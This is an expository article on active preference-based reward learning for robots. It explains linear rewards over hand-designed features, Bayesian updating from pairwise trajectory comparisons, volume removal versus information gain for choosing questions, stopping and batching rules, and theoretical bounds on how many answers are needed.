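# How many comparisons a robot needs to learn a linear reward: active preference queries over designer-chosen features

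## Learning reward weights from comparisons of robot trajectories

In active preference-based reward learning, a robot estimates what a person wants from it by showing them pairs of short movements and asking which movement in each pair is better. From the answers, the robot estimates a reward function, a formula that scores every possible movement. A planner can then look for movements that score well. "Active" means that the robot picks each pair to learn as much as it can from the answer, instead of drawing pairs at random.

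Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tried the method on simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, and much later robotics research keeps their set-up. A person compares two drives in which an orange car shares a road with a white one. The cars start from the same positions in both drives, and the white car does the same thing each time. Only the orange car's driving differs. It might pull out and pass in one drive and hang back in the other. The person picks the drive they prefer. Each comparison is a query, and each drive is a trajectory, a finite sequence of states (where the cars are, how fast they move, which way they point) and actions (steering and acceleration). For a robot arm, a trajectory might be one reach across a table.

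A person could instead show the robot what to do, but demonstrations are often hard to give. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had 15 people steer a seven-jointed robot arm from a keyboard, and many of them struggled. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". Demonstrations can mislead even when people have the skill, as many do with driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people tend to prefer a car that drives significantly more defensively than they do. Numerical ratings are hard to calibrate. Few people could say reliably whether a robot's grasp deserved a six or a seven out of ten, and raters differ in how generous they are and drift over time. Comparisons avoid this problem, and people find them easier or faster to make, according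 to research cited in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

### Features and the linear reward

A designer first writes down a few features, which are numbers that a fixed formula computes from a trajectory. The robot therefore does not learn a separate score for every trajectory. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the doctoral thesis that contains the full driving study, lists five features.

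| Feature | Formula at each time step | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Road edge | proportional to c₁·exp(−c₂·d²), where d is the distance to the road's boundary | rises as the car nears the edge |
| Lane | a similar formula for the lane | whether the car keeps to a single lane |
| Speed | (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit | gap between the car's speed and the limit |
| Heading | product of the car's heading and a vector along the road | how well the car points down the road |
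| Other car | a bell-shaped function of the distance between the cars, stretched along the other car's heading | rises as the two cars get close |

Adding up each feature over the time steps gives a list of five numbers for the whole trajectory ξ, written Φ(ξ). The reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w₅Φ₅(ξ)

Only the reward weights w are unknown, including their signs. The designer decides that closeness to the road edge is worth measuring, but the robot has to learn from the person's answers that they dislike it. The reward is linear in the features but not in the car's position or speed, since the feature formulas include squares and exponentials. Those formulas already contain much of the designer's knowledge of driving, which leaves little to learn. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) describes the linear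 assumption as commonly needed for active learning to scale, but very limiting.

Researchers have used the same construction for other robots. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies it to a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying a cup of coffee, with features for the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a delivery robot, with features for path length and the kinds of terrain the robot crosses.

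Comparisons reveal only the direction of w, which describes how the features trade off against each other. A person with weights w prefers trajectory A to trajectory B when w·Φ(A) is larger than w·Φ(B). If ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) is the difference between the two feature lists, this condition becomes w·ψ > 0. Multiplying every weight by ten does not change the sign of w·ψ, so the weights (1, 2) and (10, 20) rank all trajectories identically. Researchers therefore restrict w to the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors of length at most one, and usually start from a uniform distribution over it, which favours no direction.

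### A model of the person's answers

People make mistakes, and they waver when two options are about equally good. The usual model makes the chance of choosing a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two trajectories this reduces to a logistic curve:

P(prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

If the two rewards are equal, w·ψ is 0 and the model gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 in favour of A raises A's chance to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%, so errors become less likely as the difference grows.

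Two weight vectors that point the same way rank all trajectories alike, but the longer one predicts more consistent answers. Halving w, for example, lowers that 73% to 62%. Because w cannot be longer than one, w·ψ cannot exceed the length of ψ, so the designer's choice of units for the features limits how consistent the predicted answers can be. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) rescale the features to have equal variance under random driving. They note that one can also multiply the reward by a separate parameter β that sets how noisy the answers are. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β on each query, with a β of zero for a feature that the person ignored when answering.

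### Updating the belief

The robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible weight vectors, its belief. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the belief in every w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | w) × old belief in w

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one again. Several answers are combined by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the pair of trajectories shown.

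As an invented example, suppose there are only two features, progress along the road and the gap to the other car. Trajectory A passes quickly and close by, with Φ(A) = (3, 1). Trajectory B stays behind, with Φ(B) = (1, 2), so the difference is ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) = (2, −1). Suppose also that only three weight vectors are possible, that the robot initially considers them equally likely, and that the person chooses B.

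| Candidate | Weights | w·ψ | Chance of answering B | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Cautious | (0, 1) | −1.0 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The three chances add up to 1.25, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The hurried candidate loses most of its probability, because a driver who cares only about progress would rarely pick B. The balanced candidate's probability hardly changes, because such a driver would pick B almost as often as A.

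The weight vectors with w·ψ = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin (a line with two features, a plane with three), which cuts the unit ball in half. Choosing A moves probability towards the half where w·ψ is positive, and choosing B moves it towards the other half. No candidate's probability ever drops to exactly zero, so a mistaken answer does not ruin the estimate. If the robot repeated the question above and the person now chose A, the beliefs would become 0.19, 0.44 and 0.36. The balanced candidate would then be the most probable, which makes sense because under it the two answers to this question are nearly equally likely.

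With five features, the possible weight vectors fill a continuous ball, so the robot can't list them all, and its belief after a dozen answers has no convenient formula. The robot instead represents its belief with a sample of weight vectors drawn with a Metropolis walk. The walk starts at some point in the ball and proposes a small random step. If the belief is higher at the new point, the walk moves there. If it is lower, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old one, and otherwise stays put. Over many steps, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the belief there, so the points it visits approximate the whole distribution. Because the procedure uses only ratios, the robot never has to compute the total that Bayes' rule divides by. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use 1,000 such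 samples.

Sadigh's driving study replaces the logistic curve with a simpler function, updating the belief with min(1, exp(w·ψ)) when the person chooses A and reversing the sign of ψ when the person chooses B. Candidates on the favoured side of the plane keep all their weight, while those on the other side lose more the further they lie from the plane. In the example above, this would have given beliefs of 0.07, 0.37 and 0.55, close to the exact ones. Both functions give the belief a single peak, which makes it easy to sample, but the simpler one is faster because w = 0 is always a point of highest belief, so the walk can begin there without a search.

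### The weight alignment score

To test the method, researchers often replace the person with a simulated user, a program that answers queries according to weights the experimenter has chosen. The true weights are then known, and the weight alignment score measures how closely the belief has approached them. For each weight vector in the sample, one computes the cosine of its angle to the true weights, and the score is the average of these cosines:

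m = average of (w·w_true) / (|w| |w_true|)

A score of 1 means that every sampled vector points in exactly the true direction. A score of 0 is where learning starts: under a uniform belief, for every vector that points somewhat towards the truth another points equally far away from it, and the cosines cancel. Negative scores are possible if the answers have led the belief the wrong way. For a single vector, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. In the example, if the cautious weights are the true ones, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.84 with the one answer. (It does not start from 0 because all three candidates already point in roughly similar directions.)

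Bıyık and Sadigh instead average the weight vectors first and then take the cosine of that average. This tends to give a higher score because scatter among the samples partly cancels out. The example belief scores 0.84 by the first definition and 0.95 by theirs, so 0.95 in one study may reflect a less certain belief than 0.95 in another. The score also compares only weights, so it doesn't directly measure how well the robot would behave on a new road.

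### One bit per answer

Comparisons are easy to give, but each one carries little information. An answer with two possible outcomes contains at most one bit, whereas a rating on a 100-point scale could in principle contain more than six. But *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments in which individual ratings were often significantly noisier than individual comparisons. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough.

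An answer can give the robot at most one bit of information about the weights, and real answers seldom give that much. To get the full bit, the robot must consider both answers equally likely beforehand, and the person must be certain to answer as their weights dictate. The robot learns little from an answer it could have predicted, or from a person who sees no difference and picks at random. With the three candidates above at equal odds, the passing question gives about 0.2 bits on average, and most of the rest of the bit is lost to noise in the answer. If the two trajectories had identical features, ψ would be zero, every candidate would give each answer a probability of one half, and the belief would not change. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, conclude that it is critical to optimise what the user compares. The two rules that researchers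 have used most to do this are volume removal and information gain.

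## Two rules for choosing the next comparison: volume removal and information gain

Both rules use the robot's current belief to score every possible question, and the robot asks the highest-scoring one. It then updates its belief with the answer and scores the questions again. Planning a whole series of questions, including what to ask after each possible answer, would be ideal but is NP-hard, so the robot looks only one question ahead.

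Volume removal measures how much of the robot's belief an answer rules out, and information gain measures how much the answer reduces the robot's uncertainty. The two rules would rank questions in the same order if people never made mistakes, but when they do, volume removal can give the highest score to a question that teaches the robot nothing.

### Volume removal

The "volume" is the total probability in the robot's belief before Bayes' rule normalizes it, and it starts at 1. An answer multiplies the belief in each weight vector by a number no larger than one, so the total shrinks. The amount lost is the volume removed. In the passing example above, with three equally likely candidates, choosing B leaves (0.12 + 0.40 + 0.73)/3 = 0.42 of the volume and removes 0.58. Choosing A would remove 0.42.

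The robot has to pick the question before it knows the answer. Sadigh and colleagues prepare for the less useful answer. They score a question by the smaller of the two volumes and look for the pair of trajectories that makes this smaller volume as large as possible:

maximise over ψ: min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

Here E means the average over the belief, and ψ is again the difference between the two feature lists. The passing question scores 0.42.

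Under the logistic model, the probabilities of answers A and B add up to one for every weight vector w, so the average of 1 − P(A | w) is the robot's overall probability that the person will choose B. The score is therefore the probability of the less likely answer, and it peaks at 0.5, when the robot assigns both answers equal probability. Later papers average the two volumes, weighting each by the probability of its answer, which gives 2·P(A)·P(B). This version also peaks at 0.5, and Sadigh shows in her thesis that both versions select the same question.

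The robot estimates these averages from its M sampled weight vectors:

volume removed by answer A ≈ (1/M) · Σᵢ (1 − P(A | wᵢ))

Sadigh's robot uses this estimate to compose questions from scratch. A computer searches over the cars' starting state, the white car's actions and two sequences of steering and acceleration for the orange car. For each candidate, a model of the cars' dynamics gives the resulting positions and speeds, the designer's formulas turn these into features, and the estimate above gives the score. Because the dynamics model generates the path, every candidate is a drive the car could perform. The calculation is differentiable, so the computer can work out how a small change to any steering value would affect the score. It repeatedly adjusts all the values in a direction that raises the score, until no small change helps. Bıyık and Sadigh use a quasi-Newton method for this,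 which also estimates how the score's slope is changing.

The car's dynamics limit which comparisons the robot can present. The robot might learn most from two drives that differ only in heading, but a change in heading soon changes the car's position and its other features. The search can therefore only find the best difference ψ that the car can produce.

It is also slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds per question for simulated driving and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. Many later studies therefore use a query pool, a fixed set of trajectory pairs generated in advance. The robot computes the pool's features once and afterwards only has to score the pairs. *Asking Easy Questions* used 500,000 pairs generated from random controls. In its driving task, each trajectory has five settings of steering and acceleration, each held for ten time steps. But random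 controls rarely produce sensible driving, and Sadigh thought totally random trajectories too weak even as a baseline for her own method.

### Information gain

Information gain measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. The score of a question is the entropy of the belief now minus the average entropy after the answer:

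I = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

The entropy of a cloud of points in five dimensions is hard to estimate, but Bayes' rule offers a way around this. If an answer doubles the probability of a weight vector, then that answer is also twice as likely from a person with those weights as it is overall. One can therefore compute the same quantity from the entropy of the answers, and a comparison has only two of those:

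I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The term H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. From it one subtracts the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would remain even if the robot knew the weights. A question scores well if the robot cannot guess the answer but the person can give it confidently. With M sampled weight vectors, the estimate is

I ≈ (1/M) · Σ over answers q · Σ over samples w · P(q | w) · log₂[ P(q | w) / P̄(q) ]

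where P̄(q) is the average of P(q | w) over the samples. Volume removal needs the same probabilities, so the two rules take about the same computing time.

Bıyık and colleagues use the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate to explain why the person's uncertainty matters. At first, the person's preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. A robot designed only to halve that range would ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second. A perfectly accurate answer would eliminate half the range, but a real person can't see the difference between the two speeds.

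In *Asking Easy Questions*, the preference for easy questions comes from the subtraction in information gain, not from a separate bonus. That preference is only as good as the model of how people err. If a person stays unreliable even when the reward difference is large, contrary to the logistic curve, the robot will overestimate what it learns from their answers.

*Improving through Interaction* (2026) also gives the two terms a geometric meaning for linear rewards. The robot's uncertainty is greatest when ψ is at right angles to its current best estimate of the weights, because that estimate then predicts a tie. The person's uncertainty is smallest when the two trajectories are as far apart as possible in feature space, which makes ψ long. Information gain therefore favors a long ψ at right angles to the current estimate, while volume removal with the logistic curve does not favor length.

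*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses this rule, but with neural-network rewards. It notes that the earlier work was limited to low-dimensional models such as linear ones. Tung and colleagues use the rule with linear rewards but construct the candidate questions differently. Their robot samples weight vectors from its belief, keeps a subset that point in very different directions, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then computes the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and asks about the pair with the highest gain. Each trajectory is one that a person could plausibly want, which avoids the aimless driving found in a pool of random trajectories.

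### An example with four weight vectors

Suppose that the robot considers four weight vectors equally likely, so that its belief has an entropy of 2 bits. It can ask one of three questions:

- The identical pair shows the same trajectory twice, so every candidate answers A half the time.
- In the even split, two candidates favour A and two favour B, and each gives its preferred answer 95% of the time. (Under the logistic curve, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.9.)
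- In the three-to-one split, three candidates favour A and one favours B, with the same reliability.

| | Identical pair | Even split | Three-to-one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of answer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Volume removal, 2·P(A)·P(B) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Robot's uncertainty (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Person's uncertainty (bits) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

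Volume removal gives the identical pair and the even split the same score, because it depends only on the overall chance of each answer, which is 0.50 in both cases. It also ranks the three-to-one split below the identical pair, although the robot would learn something only from the split. (In the max-min version, the three-to-one split scores 0.275 instead of 0.40, and the order is the same.) Information gain ranks the even split first and the identical pair last.

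How much the robot learns from the three-to-one split depends on the answer. The more likely answer, A, reduces the entropy by 0.32 bits, while the less likely answer, B, reduces it by 1.21 bits because it leaves one candidate with 86% of the probability. The limit of one bit per comparison applies to the average over both answers, so an unlikely answer can exceed it.

The gains in the table also depend on people giving their preferred answer 95% of the time. If they did so only 80% of the time, the even split would yield 0.28 bits instead of 0.71, and a robot that assumed 95% would become too confident too quickly.

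### Why identical trajectories maximise volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that no question scores higher on volume removal than a pair of identical trajectories. Their three-step proof covers questions in which the person picks the best of any number K of trajectories.

1. The average volume removed equals 1 minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities. With two options this is 1 − P(A)² − P(B)², which is the same as 2·P(A)·P(B).
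2. The K probabilities add up to one, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at 1/K. No question can therefore score more than 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for a pair.
3. If all the options are identical, the person chooses each with probability 1/K whatever their weights are. The score is then exactly 1 − 1/K.

One line of the printed proof squares each candidate's probabilities before averaging over the candidates, whereas the robot's formula averages first. The upper limit is the same either way, so the theorem stands, but the order affects how other questions compare. If the robot squared first, the even split in the example would score only about 0.10, and the identical pair would be strictly better. With the robot's actual formula, the two are tied. The later version of the work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, accordingly calls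 the identical pair "a" global solution where the earlier paper had "the".

The tie extends to many other questions. At the start, when the belief is uniform over the unit ball, every weight vector has an opposite that would give the opposite answer with the same probability. Both answers to every possible question are therefore equally likely overall, and every question scores 0.5. Since logistic volume removal cannot distinguish between first questions, the robot's pick depends on random variation in its sample of weight vectors. Information gain would pick a pair with a large difference in features.

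Once the belief becomes lopsided, volume removal tends to choose pairs that look alike. When ψ is short, every candidate reward gives each answer a probability near one half, so the overall probability is also near one half. A pair with a long ψ reaches the same score only if the candidates that predict one answer almost exactly balance those that predict the other. In a large pool, the highest-scoring pair can easily be two trajectories that a person can hardly tell apart.

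Earlier studies had nevertheless found that volume removal works well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the search problem, writing that the method works "not despite the non-convexity of the optimization problem, but because of it". A non-convex problem can have many separate peaks. A search that improves the steering values step by step stops at the first peak it reaches, which is often a pair of different trajectories that teaches the robot something. A more thorough search would therefore make the questions worse. Switching from synthesis to a pool removes some of this protection, because the robot scores every pair in the pool and picks the highest.

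However, the theorem applies to the logistic curve, while the 2017 work updates its belief with the simpler function min(1, exp(±w·ψ)). When the trajectories are identical, ψ is zero and this function equals 1 for every weight vector and both answers, so the pair removes no volume and has the lowest possible score. In the four-vector example, the max-min scores with this function are 0 for the identical pair, 0.47 for the even split and 0.24 for the three-to-one split. Information gain ranks the three pairs in the same order. Making ψ longer without changing its direction also never lowers the score, so this version does favor clear differences.

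If Sadigh's search scored questions with the same function that her algorithm uses for its updates, it was never at risk of choosing identical trajectories, and the search's non-convexity isn't needed to explain why it avoided them. *Asking Easy Questions* defines volume removal with the exact answer probabilities, so its criticism of the rule and its experiments comparing volume removal with information gain apply to the logistic version.

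### Letting people answer "about equal"

So far the person has had to choose A or B even when they saw no difference. Bıyık and colleagues also tried a third answer, "about equal". Their model of it has one extra parameter, δ, which stands for the smallest reward difference that a person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

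Setting δ to zero removes the third answer and brings back the logistic curve. The experiments use δ = 1, at which a person who values both trajectories equally answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. At a reward difference of 3, the chance of "about equal" falls to 10%.

The third answer is itself informative because it lowers the probability of weight vectors that predicted a clear preference and raises the probability of those that predicted a near tie. Allowing three answers instead of two also raises the maximum average information per question from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits.

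The option also keeps an identical pair from getting the highest possible score under volume removal. The pair scores 0.64, while the maximum with three answers is 0.67, reached when all three are equally likely. But in the four-vector example with δ = 1, the even split scores only 0.59, so a robot using volume removal would still show the same trajectory twice. The even split has an information gain of 0.76 bits, and the identical pair's is still zero.

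People presumably differ in how small a difference they notice, so the robot can treat δ as another unknown and learn it along with the weights. The exact calculation then takes much more computation, because it needs a separate set of weight samples for every sampled value of δ. Bıyık and colleagues use a faster approximation that scores questions by what they reveal about the weights and δ together, but it may choose some questions that only help the robot learn δ.

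### When to stop asking

Each question takes up a person's time, and later questions usually teach the robot less. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain of each question Q and let the robot ask whichever question has the largest difference:

maximise over Q: I(Q) − c(Q)

The robot stops asking when even the best question has a negative value. The cost could reflect how long an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen or how hard the comparison is to interpret. One cost used in the experiments is a constant ε, minus the largest absolute difference in any single feature, plus the second largest. This favours questions that mostly concern one feature. For the passing question, with ψ = (2, −1), the cost is ε − 2 + 1 = ε − 1.

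Setting ε means deciding how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. The researchers set it using 100 simulated users. For each user, they found the value of ε that would have stopped the questions once the alignment score had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row, and then they averaged these values. Computing the alignment score requires the true weights, so a designer can't tune ε this way on a real person and would have to use the value from simulation.

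*Asking Easy Questions* offers a proof that this rule is optimal. Suppose even the best available question provides less information than it costs. The information from several further questions is the sum of what each adds to the ones before it. Mutual information is submodular, which here means that a question adds no more after other questions than it would if asked now. Each further question therefore adds less information than it costs, and so does the whole series.

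This argument depends on several assumptions:

- Answers depend only on the weights and on the trajectories shown. A person who gets tired, or who adjusts to earlier questions, breaks this assumption.
- The robot really finds the best question. A local search may miss a question that is still worth asking.
- Costs do not fall over time, as they could if people answered faster with practice.
- The robot fixes the remaining questions in advance.

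The last assumption is the most awkward, since the robot chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. In their later paper, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular, the corresponding property for questions that depend on earlier answers. They make this point about greedy selection and leave the stopping proof unchanged, but the problem affects that proof too.

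The rule can make the robot stop too early, as an invented example shows. Three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, people answer without error, and each question carries a penalty of 0.48 bits. The best question separates the leading candidate from the other two. It yields 0.47 bits on average, which is less than the penalty, so the robot stops. If it asked anyway, the answer would rule out the leading candidate one time in ten, and the robot could then use a second question, worth a full bit, to tell the other two apart. This plan yields 0.57 bits on average against an average penalty of 0.53, so the first question would have been worth asking. The rule is a sensible heuristic, but the proof does not establish that it is optimal for a robot that adapts its questions.

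### Choosing questions in batches

After every answer, the robot has to sample weight vectors again and search for a new question while the person waits. In one study with a real robot arm, this took about 45 seconds per question, and several participants complained about the wait. Bıyık and Sadigh save time by choosing ten questions at once and updating the belief only after the person has answered all ten. Several people can also answer a batch in parallel, as long as they want the same thing from the robot.

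The simplest batch consists of the ten questions with the highest scores. These tend to be nearly identical, so after the first answer the other nine add little information. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore begin with the 200 highest-scoring questions from a pool of 500,000 and use one of three methods to pick ten that differ. Each question is a point in feature space, given by its ψ.

**Medoids.** The computer groups the 200 points into ten clusters and takes the most central question of each.

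The **boundary medoids** method keeps only the points on the outer boundary of the cloud (its convex hull) and then clusters them. The chosen questions end up further apart.

**Successive elimination** finds the two closest questions, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left. This always keeps the highest-scoring question, because a question is discarded only when a nearby one scores higher.

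Successive elimination averaged 3.8 to 5.5 seconds per question across five simulated tasks, while choosing questions one at a time took 79 to 189 seconds. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that these timings favour the batch methods, because those methods picked from a ready-made pool while the one-at-a-time method synthesised each question. They argue that batches would be faster even if both methods used a pool, since the robot would run the Metropolis walk once per ten answers instead of after each one.

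Batching makes the robot ask more questions, because it chooses the tenth question in a batch without knowing the answers to the previous nine, some of which may have made the tenth uninformative. Larger batches save more time but waste more questions. The waste is probably greatest at the beginning, when each answer changes the robot's belief most, and in these experiments the first batch was chosen at random. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and gradually making them larger.

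Successive elimination considers closeness first and uses the scores only to decide which of two neighbours to drop. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, combine scores and differences in a single formula. A determinantal point process assigns a probability to every possible batch. For a batch of two questions with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, where s = 1 means identical, this probability is proportional to

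q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

A batch's probability rises with its questions' scores and falls with their similarity. Two questions with a similarity of 0.9 get about a quarter of the probability of an equally high-scoring pair with a similarity of 0.5. For larger batches, a determinant accounts for scores and similarity in the same way, and two extra parameters set how much scores and diversity count. The robot should ask the most probable batch, but finding it exactly is again NP-hard, so the computer approximates it, for instance by adding one question at a time. On four simulated robot tasks, this method learned rewards significantly better than the earlier batch methods in all but one statistical comparison.

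The early batch methods scored questions by volume removal. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, switch to information gain, citing cases where volume removal fails. They still use min(1, exp(±w·ψ)) to sample the belief.

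## What theory says about how many answers are needed

The number of answers a robot needs depends on how many weights there are and how precisely it has to estimate them. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, so each possible set of weights is a point on a sphere (with two features, a circle). At first the robot assigns every point equal probability. Suppose it can stop once the cosine between its estimate and the true weights is at least 0.95, an angle of at most 18.2 degrees. It then has to narrow the sphere down to a round cap extending 18.2 degrees from its centre.

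### A floor from counting bits

With d features, a cap of angle θ covers this share of the sphere:

share = ∫₀^θ sin^(d−2)(φ) dφ ÷ ∫₀^π sin^(d−2)(φ) dφ

For four features, this simplifies to (θ − sin θ · cos θ)/π, with θ in radians. An angle of 18.2 degrees is 0.3176 radians, so the cap covers 0.0067 of the sphere, or about 1/150.

N answers, each A or B, can turn out in 2^N ways, so the robot can end up with at most 2^N different estimates. For the robot to succeed whatever the true weights are, the caps around these estimates must cover the whole sphere. N must therefore be at least log₂(1/share), which is 7.2 for four features. Seven answers allow only 128 estimates, so the robot needs at least eight answers, however well it picks its questions. If it were allowed to fail half the time, it would still need at least seven.

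People also make mistakes. An answer that is right with probability p carries at most

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 0.71 bits for an answer that is right 95% of the time, as in the even split above, and 0.19 bits for one that is right 75% of the time (a reward difference of 1.1 under the logistic curve). Dividing the bits required by the bits per answer gives the minimum number of answers, shown in the last two columns below. All the figures are calculated from the two formulas, not taken from a published study.

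| Features | Cap's share of the sphere | Bits | Floor, no mistakes | Floor, 95% right | Floor, 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 150 | 7.2 | 8 | 11 | 39 |
| 5 | 1 in 542 | 9.1 | 10 | 13 | 49 |
| 20 | 1 in 43 billion | 35.3 | 36 | 50 | 188 |

Each extra feature adds between 1.7 and 1.9 bits, so the lower bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, d. Halving the angle takes only about d − 1 more bits. With four features, raising the cosine to 0.99 increases the requirement from 7.2 bits to 10.7.

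The floor applies to a single best estimate, while the weight alignment score averages over the whole belief, but the two are close in practice. If a belief over four weights were spread evenly over such a cap, and the true weights could be anywhere in it, the score would average 0.94.

Tens of answers can therefore be enough mainly because there are few features. The designer has reduced everything a person might want to four or five numbers, and a direction in so few dimensions takes fewer than ten bits to describe. The counts are in the tens rather than around eight because people make mistakes and the questions are imperfect. For example, if the robot can already predict an answer with 80% confidence, that answer gives only 0.72 bits, even from a person who never errs.

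### Why later answers carry less information

Under the logistic curve, a person's accuracy depends on the question, although the last two columns treat it as fixed. Late in learning, the remaining candidates for w are close together, so a question can only separate them if some give trajectory A a slightly higher reward and others B. The two rewards are then nearly equal under every candidate, and the person answers almost at random. If half the candidates put A ahead by a reward difference of 1 and half put B ahead by the same amount, the answer provides 0.16 bits. Halving the difference leaves about a quarter of the information, so the answer provides 0.044 bits at a difference of 0.5 and 0.011 bits at 0.25.

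The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on how precisely noisy data can determine an unknown quantity, gives a rough idea of the cost. If the true weights have length one and every feature difference ψ has length L, reaching a typical error of θ takes about

N ≈ 4(d − 1)² / (L² · θ²)

answers. With L = 3 and the same 18.2 degrees, this is about 40 answers for four features, 71 for five and 1,600 for twenty. (These too are new calculations. The bound is only approximate when answers are few.) Doubling L would cut each number to a quarter, so a robot that can show strongly contrasting trajectories has a large advantage. If the contrasts cannot get any stronger, the count grows with the square of the number of features, much faster than the bit count.

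Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, prove bounds of the same shape for a related problem. Each item, such as a dish, is a point in a d-dimensional space, and the person prefers whichever of two items is closer to an unknown ideal point. Comparisons again cut the space with planes, and the logistic curve again governs mistakes. Whatever questions one asks, the mean squared error after i answers is at least

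d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

for ideal points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length one. At best, then, every d answers halve the typical distance to the truth. The robot's weights need d − 1 because their length doesn't matter.

Canal and colleagues also analyse a strategy that asks questions whose two answers are equally likely and that cut the belief across its widest direction. Shrinking the belief to a variance of about ε takes, up to constant factors, no more than

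d · log(1/ε) + d² · log(1/ε) / (ε · k²)

answers on average, where k measures how reliable the answers are. The first term matches the lower limit for any strategy. The second is the price of noise, and like the Cramér–Rao estimate it grows with d² and with 1/ε. The proven lower limit has no such noise term, but they suspect that this only reflects a weakness in their analysis.

The result concerns the volume of the belief, and a small volume does not guarantee a small error. A needle-shaped belief has almost no volume but leaves one combination of weights nearly unknown.

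### Half-spaces and rankings

Learning linear preferences is a case of an older machine learning problem, finding an unknown plane through the origin from labelled points. Each comparison gives a point ψ, and the person's answer is its label. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) establishes how many labels this takes when every label is correct. To mispredict at most a fraction ε of new comparisons, a learner needs on the order of d/ε labels if the points are random and d · log(1/ε) if it chooses them. The result holds for points drawn from any log-concave distribution, a broad family that includes the bell curve.

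The learner works in rounds, querying only points in a narrow band around its current plane, where the label is least certain. About d labels per round are enough to halve the error, and the learner then halves the width of the band.

The improvement is exponential in 1/ε, but modest at the precision considered here. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 18.2 degrees means mispredicting 10% of comparisons. Ignoring the unknown constants, 1/ε is then 10 and log₂(1/ε) is 3.3, so choosing the questions reduces the number needed by a factor of about three. At a cosine of 0.999, the factor would be 11.

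The exponential advantage also depends on how people err. Balcan and Long show that it holds if every label is wrong with at most some fixed probability below one half. The logistic curve doesn't meet this condition, because its error rate approaches one half as the two trajectories become equally good. For such noise, their bound is weaker and grows as (1/ε)^(2α), where ε is now the error beyond that of the best possible plane. The logistic curve corresponds to α = 1/2, since tilting the plane by a small angle θ adds an error proportional to θ². Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound then grows as 1/θ², like the Cramér–Rao estimate.

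Sometimes a robot only has to rank a fixed set of trajectories. Without any assumption about the reward, ranking 100 trajectories takes at least 525 answers, because there are 100! possible orders. A linear reward over four features rules out nearly all of them. Each of the 4,950 pairs defines a plane through the origin, and that many planes cut four-dimensional space into at most about 40 billion regions, one for each possible order. Identifying one region takes about 35 bits, compared with about 525 bits for an order chosen from all 100! possibilities.

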